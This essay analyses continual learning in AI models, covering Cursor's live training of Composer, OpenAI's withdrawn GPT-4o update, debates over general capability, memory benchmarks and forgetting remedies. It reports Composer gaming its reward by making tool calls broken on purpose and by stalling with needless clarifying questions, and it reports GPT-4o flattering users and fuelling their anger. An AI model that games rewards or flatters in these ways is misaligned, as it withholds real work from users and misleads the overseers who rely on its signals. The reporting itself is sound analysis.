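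Even some of that may not require changing the weights. In June 2026 OpenAI added Record & Replay to Codex, its coding and work agent. A worker demonstrates a task once, and the software turns the recording into a reusable skill. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) recommends the feature for stable, repeatable workflows that are easier to show than to describe. The feature would presumably help much less with work full of exceptions.

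Privacy also makes firm-specific learning hard to centralise in the way Drexler proposed. Firms may not want competitors to benefit from what a model learns while working for them, so Devotion promises not to share what its model learns about one client with anyone else. If a thousand firms each had a model that learned separately, evaluators would have to test a thousand changing systems.

### Learning from results

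Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has gone furthest in public towards a product that improves through use. It first trained Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accepted its suggestions. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

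Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a harder case because it carries out whole tasks. Developers usually train such agents in simulated workplaces, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Cursor therefore trains Composer on real users. It releases a version, collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it, and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several versions in a day.

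Cursor keeps the cycle short because each round of training works best on data from the current version of the model. An older version made different choices, and training on its data also makes the model more likely to take a rewarded habit too far. Even fresh data is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches of it to make progress.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error. Jackson and colleagues do not say how much simulated training would have produced the same gains, so the figures can't be used to calculate how many months a rival would be delayed by keeping its weights frozen.

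Cursor reports two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor had been discarding any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by writing none. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This habit is hard to recognise as a fault because a question is often the right response to a vague request. The model would have ended up making far fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

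Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will complain, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. By their own account, the argument depends on the reward truly capturing what users want. In the case of the clarifying questions, it was the company's monitoring that caught the problem.

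Cursor's method is close to Drexler's proposal, since the company learns centrally and tests each version before release. The main difference is speed. Five hours is enough to run automated tests for a drop in quality, which is the purpose Jackson and colleagues describe, but it leaves little time for outside evaluators or for people to spend a few days trying the model. If learning from users is acceptable when the developer tests the result, how long the developer tests matters more than whether the weights change.

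### When users reward the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw it, even though it had had days to spare before the release. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please people, by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

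The ratings were one reward among many, and OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Users had attacked Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 by teaching it to post abuse, but nobody was attacking OpenAI's model.

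OpenAI did not test the model for sycophancy, and the results of the tests it did run looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. OpenAI decided to release it because of their response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

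OpenAI trained the update away from users and froze it before release, so this was not continual learning in the weights, and freezing them did not prevent the failure. Freezing made the failure easier to reverse, because the previous version was still available and OpenAI knew which release had caused the trouble. In the two days that OpenAI spent watching how people used the new model, a company that released an update every five hours could have released nine more versions. It could still restore an old one, but it would first have to work out when the problem began, which might be unclear if the problem developed gradually.

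The episode is also evidence against relying on users to catch a model that games its reward. Cursor has a better signal than OpenAI had, because a programmer usually finds out when code doesn't run, while a person who enjoys being flattered may never realise that the advice was bad. But an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in a codebase for months, and a model rewarded for edits that last would be rewarded for that one too.

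OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. This tightened its restrictions on releases, but OpenAI kept users' ratings as a source of reward.

### Will customers pay for learning?

Demand is clearest for memory, though companies increasingly offer it for free. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced their fuller versions to subscribers first and later offered memory to everyone. Cost was one obstacle, and OpenAI cut the computation needed to serve its new system to free users by a factor of about five before releasing it to them.

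Competition was another reason to make memory free. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that Anthropic opened memory to free users as it tried to keep a sudden wave of new consumers. Anthropic also made it easy for them to import their histories from other chatbots. A person who has spent two years teaching ChatGPT about her work has a reason to stay with it, so a rival has to offer both memory and a way to move it. This suggests that a developer that refused to offer memory would lose users, though it doesn't show how much revenue memory brings in.

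The commercial case for live training is harder to judge. By May 2026 Cursor had more than $2 billion in annualised revenue, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), and SpaceX had announced plans to buy it for $60 billion. But Cursor's customers are paying for a whole editor, and the gains it reported from live training were small. When it launched Composer 2.5 that month, it attributed the model's improvements to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. The model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and Cursor reported that these also led to reward hacking, so a company can't avoid the problem just by giving up live training.

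The most quoted evidence about firms is a gap between productivity and profit. Tech.eu reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 executives, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings, almost the same share as a year earlier. Devotion's founders think a key reason is that AI lacks knowledge of the firm using it. If they are right, the market for systems that learn inside firms could be very large.

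The survey only weakly supports this explanation. It shows that most firms have not turned AI into profit, but that could also be because staff spend the time they save on work that earns nothing, or because firms have yet to reorganise around the technology. It also doesn't show that executives who report no effect on earnings would pay for a model that learns. A better test would compare errors and costs between similar teams using the same frontier model with and without firm-specific learning. Devotion has not published such a comparison.

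### Firms that want the same model tomorrow

Many business customers also have reasons to resist a model that changes. Gabe Goodhart, chief architect of AI open innovation at IBM, thinks continual learning could produce personal models if developers deploy it carefully. But he points out that companies' trust in a model currently depends on its weights staying fixed. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," he said. A model that kept learning might treat two users differently, which would create consistency and security problems.

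The default settings of workplace products fit this caution. Anthropic turns Claude's memory on for individual users and leaves it off for organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans. OpenAI lets the owner of an Enterprise account turn memory off for everyone, and its dots are off by default for Enterprise customers. The company also promises not to train its models on business customers' content. Privacy may explain these choices better than a wish for a testable model, since a firm has reason to worry about where its secrets go even if the software's behaviour never changes. Either way, the sellers expect organisations to be slower than individuals to accept lasting changes.

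A frozen model with a separate, readable store of skills for each firm would give customers much of what they want. The firm could test a recorded skill, approve it and keep using it until someone deliberately replaced it. This would work worst for the expertise that staff find hardest to write down or demonstrate, where a system that learns by updating its weights would help most.

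## Is continual learning the missing ingredient for general capability?

Some researchers argue that AI cannot become generally capable without learning on the job. If they are right, a developer that keeps its models' weights frozen may never catch up with a rival that doesn't, however much computing power it buys.

People who argue this way often treat three claims as one: that continual learning is useful, that general capability requires it, and that it must change the weights. Someone could accept the first two and still be satisfied with a model that has frozen weights and keeps excellent notes. Developers seeking general capability would have to unfreeze the weights only if it requires a kind of learning that notes can't provide.

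### Why employees improve and models don't

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than 100 hours building tools with language models to rewrite transcripts, pick clips and draft essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that they never got better. His human editors had noticed many small things about what his audience likes and improved their work to match. A model could pick up his taste during a session, after he rewrote some of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

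Patel compares refining a language model's prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next, who has to play from them alone. No child would learn the saxophone this way. Automatic summaries have the same weakness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses long sessions into a summary, and Patel found that it would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it.

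The saxophone analogy makes the case look stronger than it is, because playing an instrument is a physical skill and office work is mostly language. If a model reads a note that the audience dislikes long introductions, it can act on it immediately. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under Patel's essay that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve these podcasting problems. He thought models were limited on most useful tasks by something else. For example, they could not match a programmer who had three hours, typically because they were bad agents or got confused.

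Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* uses AI companies' spending as evidence about how close general AI is. The companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general AI is not close if they won't. One reply is that a company can teach a model a common skill once and provide it to every user. Patel accepts this for browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him that she had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks it isn't worth building one training pipeline for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next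 small task.

The example is more convincing than the dilemma, because a company might train a model on Excel just to sell the result this year, whatever it expects models to learn by themselves later.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel asks why models had been slow to master using a computer, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He answers that a task must also be "grindable". A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in a thousand identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising at its checkout. Developers can build a fake Amazon, but they can't build a realistic fake of an election, a court case or a new rocket company, where an attempt may take years and nobody can rerun it to see which decision mattered. A model would have to learn these skills from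 a few real attempts.

Those attempts happen after release. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computation goes on serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet the model encounters a firm's unwritten habits, and the mistakes it tends to make in real work, only when people use it. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never had an internship. He overstates things a little when he says laboratories throw this data away, since Cursor and OpenAI have both trained on users' reactions. Laboratories also leave some of the data unused deliberately, to protect business customers' data.

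### Experience and efficiency

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, finds the phrase "continual learning" odd because he thinks all learning is continual. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, a former student who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience instead of relying mainly on human data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises what Sutton and another former student call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs continuous updating. This is a good reason to update a model, but developers already do that through regular, tested releases.

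Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, according to Transformer. But the remark Patel put at the top of their November 2025 interview is about a different weakness, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model that learns little from each example would gain little from learning continually. For example, if it needed thousands of labelled slides to recognise the biologist's macrophages, it would not learn to do so in a week beside her.

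Researchers call this sample efficiency. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) puts the number of words a person sees and hears by adulthood at 200 million, on a generous estimate, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Dwarkesh Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, though at ten trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold. He argues that larger models won't close the gap, because the equations relating performance to model size and data in DeepMind's Chinchilla study imply that even a model with infinitely many weights would cut the data needed by only a factor of ten.

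The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a proposed design that Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik published in March 2026. System A learns by watching and predicting, as a language model does in pretraining. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. At present, engineers choose the data and decide when each kind of learning happens. In the proposed design, System M would make those decisions, monitoring prediction errors and uncertainty to choose what to attend to and whether to explore. System M would stay fixed during an agent's lifetime, but simulated evolution over millions of lifetimes would improve it.

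Such a system would not have frozen weights. If it also picks its own data and adjusts its own learning, people no longer curate what it learns, and it plays a large part in its own improvement. The three researchers acknowledge the risks but think autonomous learning is worth studying.

### How GPT-5 scored zero on memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that underlies most human intelligence tests, and gives each ability 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, which was GPT-5's only zero.

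The ten points for storage cover three kinds of memory. Four go to associations, such as matching names to faces, keeping to a user's preferences or carrying out a procedure someone has taught the system. Three go to remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three to exact recall of things like phone numbers. For example, a tester shows the system a new 3,000-word story, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences and then asks about the plot. The tester must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off.

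A model with frozen weights and an empty context window is bound to fail a test of what it remembers from earlier sessions. But by the time GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT could draw on past conversations, so it could presumably still have followed an instruction to use the Oxford comma a week after receiving it, which is one of the paper's examples. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval from outside stores "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. Their score of zero therefore reflects the bare model more than the product people use. The blog post *Continual Learning* also criticizes them for giving little detail about how they scored each ability.

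The same post distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. A home robot that can recall which plants it watered last week has stored that experience, but it has learned only if it gets better at keeping plants alive. Most of the test items check storage, so even a score of ten out of ten would not show that a model could improve at a job the way Patel's editors did.

Memory is also necessary by definition, since no system can score 100% without it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks the scoring is still too lenient, because a system could lose only ten points for retaining nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that a single zero can drag down. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory would have a form of amnesia. Their definition is a reasonable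 one for human-like intelligence, but they say it does not measure economic value, so a system could fall short of it and still do a great deal of paid work.

### The case for notes and long context

Critics of the claim that continual learning is the missing ingredient mostly accept that AI should learn after release. They think a model with frozen weights can do this well enough if it has a long context window and good notes, and if a better base model replaces it every few months.

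Patel himself states their case well. If a new employee takes six months to become productive, he asks, why not fit those six months into the context window? He estimates that a person takes in at most 2,000 words an hour. Six months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,000 hours, or two million words. Several companies already offered context windows of one to two million tokens when Transformer surveyed the field, so the six months would nearly fit. An agent that reads code or watches a screen would fill the window much sooner.

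Models also tend to get worse as the context window fills up. Dario Amodei told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter contexts than it serves to users. If so, training on longer contexts should help. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones, in which case training in simulators won't prepare a model to run a business. Amodei's remark is compatible with both readings.

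The policy analyst Samuel Hammond argued in February 2026 that learning in context is almost enough. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, which it uses to produce later tokens. The weights stay the same, but the model behaves as if they had changed to suit what it has read. Hammond expects developers to find ways to compress these results into a small change to the weights between sessions. He doubts they would gain much from this while they keep releasing smarter base models.

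Dean Ball, another policy analyst, changed his mind that month after using new coding agents. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would look through his earlier work, find that a dataset had once needed an unusual preparation step, and plan for that step. He saw no reason not to call this learning on the job. Coding is an easy case, though, because programmers leave a written record of almost everything they do.

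According to Transformer, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI considers continual learning a distraction for researchers, since larger systems will give results indistinguishable from it. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks even models at roughly current levels would transform the economy without continual learning. His *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* answers the June 2025 essay at length and is less sceptical about the pace of progress. He later raised the practical objection that putting lessons into weights causes a delay. When a better base model arrives, its owner must teach it everything again or stay one model behind, whereas a file of notes can move to the new model in minutes.

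Amodei has said publicly that there is some evidence that continual learning is less difficult than it seems, which suggests that he expects to solve the problem rather than avoid it.

Regular new releases aren't enough on their own. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that a model retrained every month on records of successful work would gain general knowledge but still not know what had happened so far in its current job. Some form of memory is therefore hard to avoid, but it could still be a text file.

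### What the benchmarks found

Several groups have built tests that could settle part of this dispute. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives a system a sequence of related problems with a hidden pattern that it can discover only through experience. In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with badly named columns and inconsistent price formats. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it needs fewer. After 20 questions, the testers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

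A strong model may do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and the maximum is 1, a gain of 25% means that experience raises its score to 0.55. These are some of the average gains across the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals:

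| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notes the model writes for itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Full history in the context window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
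| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

The simplest method did about as well as any other. Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats dedicated memory systems, although Mem0 matched it on GPT-5.4. Even the best system missed about three-quarters of the possible improvement. Agents often kept wrong ideas they had formed early, despite feedback contradicting them. In a task about disease outbreaks, they learned almost nothing, even though experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to find.

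This counts against the view that context was already enough in spring 2026. But it doesn't show that changing the weights would work better, because Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes them. They also picked tasks in which experience matters, so we can't infer from the results how much ordinary work is like that. Their sequences contain only tens of problems, far fewer than an employee meets in six months.

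*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues. The benchmark uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test an agent's memory and its ability to combine lessons from different tasks. Controlling the sequence should help testers tell whether an agent forgot a useful lesson or never had the chance to learn it.

Other experiments suggest that stored experience usually helps, but that the benefit depends on how an agent organises it. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models. Every combination with memory beat the same software without it, but adding a specialised memory system to the agent's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that written skills helped with clear, repeatable workflows and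 much less with open-ended tasks. Stronger models did not reliably write better skills.

Written lessons can also interfere with one another, much as new training can overwrite old abilities. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents with fixed weights repaired several kinds of code in turn. An agent that used one memory for everything did slightly worse on average than one that never updated its memory. Sorting the lessons by type of task and testing each one before storing it raised the average score to 0.055 above that of the agent that never updated its memory.

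### Frozen models kept improving

Frozen models have improved greatly without lasting memory. On the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, although both scored zero for memory storage. According to Patel's June 2026 summary of their case, optimists add that models keep getting better at learning within a session and can work on more ambitious problems for longer. These gains don't show that a model would still remember what it learned a week later.

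Patel's position also shifted. In December 2025 he said that models lacked the abilities needed to create broad economic value, and dismissed the idea that companies were merely slow to adopt AI. By June 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he took the laboratories' recent revenue as a sign that training models on common office tasks was enormously valuable. He explained that a developer can train very inefficiently and still make money because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He still expected demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2027, because they often face problems unlike anything in the training data.

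His concession leaves a narrower and more plausible argument. Frozen models can apparently take over many common tasks, but jobs full of unusual problems may still require a system that keeps learning as it works.

### Useful, necessary or in the weights?

The evidence clearly supports the claim that continual learning is useful. Experience improved most systems, even with today's crude methods.

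Whether general capability requires continual learning depends partly on the definition of general capability. A system that must match every human mental ability needs a lasting memory, but one that must do most office work might not need much more than good notes. The case for continual learning is also weaker if it means that developers must solve it before anything else. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI systems could first become superhuman at AI research and then invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Patel thinks it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that has defeated people for decades. Those past failures don't tell us much about what thousands of AI programmers working without rest could do, but nobody has demonstrated this route either. It would also break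 a different restriction, because the developer could keep its models' weights frozen only by letting AI systems design their successors.

The claim that learning must change the weights has the least support. Patel argues that a record of everything a model has seen can't grow forever, and that people compress their experiences, which helps them find general patterns. His argument is plausible for skills that experts can't put into words. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be a small add-on module that continually adjusts a model's weights. A developer could remove the module to recover the model it had tested, but people could not read what the module had learned.

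A fair test would give two copies of a model the same sequence of tasks and the same computing budget, then let one keep notes and the other update its weights. Continual Learning Bench could be used for this comparison, since it accepts any learning method. Cursor's live training is some evidence that changing the weights helps, but Cursor reported gains of only a few per cent and did not compare them with the gains from better notes.

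### Why the claim creates pressure even if it is false

A company doesn't need to be sure that continual learning is essential to start working on it. If its executives see a 20% chance that the first developer to solve the problem will take the whole market, a freeze on weights looks to them like a 20% chance of ruin. In a June 2025 essay, Patel argues that the prize might be so large because copies of a model could work in every profession and pool their lessons, while a human learns one job at a time. Such a model might become superintelligent without further improvements to its algorithms. Patel also quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, describing a complete solution as "game set match".

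Some companies depend on this idea for their survival. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, their target is a mind with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Most developers lose some capability by keeping weights frozen and can weigh that loss against safety, but Oak Lab would have no product if it did the same. Sequoia Capital has also interviewed Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of Engram about memory and continual learning.

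Established companies are exploring continual learning too. According to Transformer, Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a frozen model, and the module changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. New benchmarks could add to the pressure by giving researchers a score to beat. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 sequences of assignments from 89 professional roles. But it counts changes to stored information as continual learning, as well as changes to weights, so developers can compete while keeping their models' weights frozen.

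Many of the people in this debate have a financial interest in it. Sutskever, Sutton and Javed run companies that benefit if investors think today's models lack something fundamental. LeCun has left Meta to start a company pursuing an alternative to language models. Amodei sells frozen models, so he benefits if customers and investors believe the gap is small or will soon close. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence. Patel's concession about revenue is stronger evidence because it undercuts his own earlier argument.

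Patel has since given reasons to doubt that the winner would take everything. He expects progress to be gradual, with one laboratory releasing an early version and others soon working out how to copy it. He also expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work and the next thousand much less. If he is right, a developer that kept its weights frozen could let a rival go first and see what went wrong, while falling perhaps only a few months behind.

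## What has kept continual learning out of frontier models so far?

Despite this pressure, the leading developers still freeze their models' weights before release. They may be acting out of caution, since changing a model after release invalidates its safety tests, or they may do it because nobody has found a good way to let the weights change. The reason affects how long the freeze will last, because developers who only lack a working method will drop the restriction once they have one, while those who value it may keep it under pressure. The evidence suggests the main reason is technical difficulty, although some of the difficulties are also safety problems.

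### Where a deployed system can change

An AI agent has five parts that can change after release, and developers already let some of them change freely.

| Part | What can change | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the current session | Every chatbot and agent |
| Memory store | Saved facts, notes and skills | Standard in ChatGPT and Claude |
| Surrounding program | The code that decides when to call the model and what to show it | People make most changes, but some research agents rewrite their own code |
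| Tools | The software the model can operate | People add most tools, but some agents write and keep their own |
| Weights | What the model itself has learned | Rare, with Cursor's live training as the best-known example |

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post from early 2026, compares today's systems to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new memories and relies on a diary. Developers have become good at managing the context that serves as a system's diary. For example, a research method called Context-Folding trains an agent to split off part of a task, finish it and keep only a short summary, which cuts the context it needs to about a tenth.

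Tools that agents write for themselves have had less success. A badly built tool can make an agent permanently worse, and an agent with thousands of tools may struggle to pick the right one. But people can delete a bad tool, which they can't do with a bad change to the weights.

### New training overwrites old abilities

Training adjusts each weight to reduce the model's errors on the current examples. If those examples are all about medicine, the calculation doesn't account for how the adjustments affect the model's maths. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The medical training lowered its maths score by 32.5 percentage points, to 44.1%.

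Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known remedy from 2017, adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight number i, and θ*_i is the value it had when the old training ended. The formula squares the difference between them, so a move in either direction adds to the penalty and a big move adds disproportionately more. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how much weight i matters to the old task, judged by how sensitive the model's performance on that task is to a change in the weight. The sign Σ adds the results for all the weights. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. (The division by two just makes the calculus tidier.)

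Suppose λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.2. If the first has an F of 10, its move adds 0.5 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2 to the penalty. If the second has an F of 0.1, its move adds only 0.002. Training will therefore mostly change weights like the second, while the important weights, which have a high F, stay closer to their old values.

The method doesn't work very well on language models. It considers weights one at a time, so it can miss damage that comes from changing several together. λ is also hard to set, because a low value lets the model forget and a high one stops it from learning. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) used the penalty while teaching LLaMA2-7B to write code. The model solved 8.5% of the problems in a coding test, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

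Newer methods control more directly which weights can change. Sparse memory fine-tuning gives a model a bank of memory slots and updates only the ones the new material activates most. It causes less forgetting than retraining all the weights or training a small add-on.

Nested Learning, from the researchers who designed Titans, divides a model into blocks that update at different speeds, so that fast blocks can learn new material while slow ones preserve what the model learned earlier. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which models had to learn two rarely written languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that learned only from its context window lost most of the first language when given the second. A model with three levels of memory did almost as well as one that had to learn only one language.

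These results come from small models. The largest version of Hope, the design built entirely on Nested Learning, had 1.3 billion weights. The researchers also adapted an existing Llama model with 8 billion weights. The largest Titans model had 760 million. Nobody has publicly shown that either design prevents forgetting in a frontier-sized model.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues describe SEAL, a method that has a model write its own training material and then trains the model on it. Over successive updates, the model's performance on earlier tasks gradually declined. They had not trained it to retain old tasks, so the result is a baseline for later work and doesn't establish a limit on the approach.

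### Most conversations don't show what to learn

Even a model that never forgot anything would need a way to determine what to learn. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan three days in Lisbon, reads the answer and leaves. Her leaving doesn't show whether she loved the plan or thought it was useless. If she complains that the second day is too full, it's unclear whether the model should plan lighter days for everyone, only for her, or only for people travelling with small children. The conversation doesn't contain a better plan that the model could imitate, and the chatbot gets no feedback from the trip itself a month later.

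People face the same problem, but they can often judge their own work. A writer may reread a draft and see that it is dull without anyone telling her. Models are worse at this, and a model rewarded for approving its own answers may learn to approve bad ones. Models also learn less from each example, which is a serious handicap when useful feedback is rare.

An AI developer could train on every conversation anyway, but this could damage a model's abilities as easily as improve them. Learning from users is easier in programming because the developer can see whether they keep the code, which helps explain why Cursor could train on live use. OpenAI had trouble with thumbs-up ratings because they were a plentiful but misleading signal.

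SEAL's reward signal is clear but takes a lot of computation. SEAL rewards the model for writing material that improves its test results after an update, so each reward requires fine-tuning and testing the whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 attempts run one after another would take about 3.5 to 5.2 days. SEAL also needs a test for each text it trains on, so it can't use the much larger supply of text that has no tests.

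A reader of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* thinks data is the biggest bottleneck for a related reason. Books and PDFs rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so a model trained on them has few examples of learning to follow. This reader thinks Titans might already be capable of a crude form of continual learning if trained on the right data. Another reader expected the data to come from deployment, where agents make plenty of mistakes. That seems plausible, but a person or system would still have to identify which of the agents' actions were mistakes.

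### The cost of a private copy

A company can run one copy of a model for many users at once. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a token, so the company groups users' requests and uses each read for the whole group. This only works if all the requests in the group use the same weights.

Imagine a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. One copy takes up 1 terabyte. If each user's copy learned separately, a million users would need a million terabytes of storage. To produce one token for each of 100 users, the chips would have to read 100 terabytes instead of one. (Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce both figures.)

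An adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a frozen model, takes up much less space. One with 0.1% as many weights as the model takes up 1 gigabyte. The chips would then read 1.1 terabytes for the group of 100 users, only 10% more than without adapters. Adapters for a million users would need a thousand terabytes of storage, which a large company could afford. But each adapter would still be roughly 80,000 times larger than a 2,000-word file of notes, which takes up about 12 kilobytes.

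Learning also needs computation that ordinary use does not. Titans calculates updates to its memory module while it answers, which requires keeping a running record as large as the module.

These serving costs matter most for consumer chatbots. If a thousand employees shared one private copy of the trillion-weight model, it would take up 1 gigabyte per employee. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that firms might pay for such a model because a senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year. Serving costs therefore do little to explain why large firms don't already have frontier models that learn on the job.

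### A model that edited its own weights

In the self-editing experiment of November 2026, mentioned earlier, software blocked the usual training methods. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, instead gave their 27-billion-weight model its graded answers to practice maths problems and a workspace where it could inspect and change its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare an edited version with the original on the same problems.

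In eight sessions, the software also checked the model's chosen edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted its edit in three of these sessions and withdrew it in the other five. The best edit produced the gain of 6.6 percentage points described earlier, which has not yet been replicated, and another added 4.0 points.

The model probably didn't learn much new maths. The original model often failed because it ran out of space before giving an answer, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit changed one setting by the same amount in every layer of a particular type, and the edited model ran out of space less often. This repair is useful, but it is very different from learning a firm's habits over six months.

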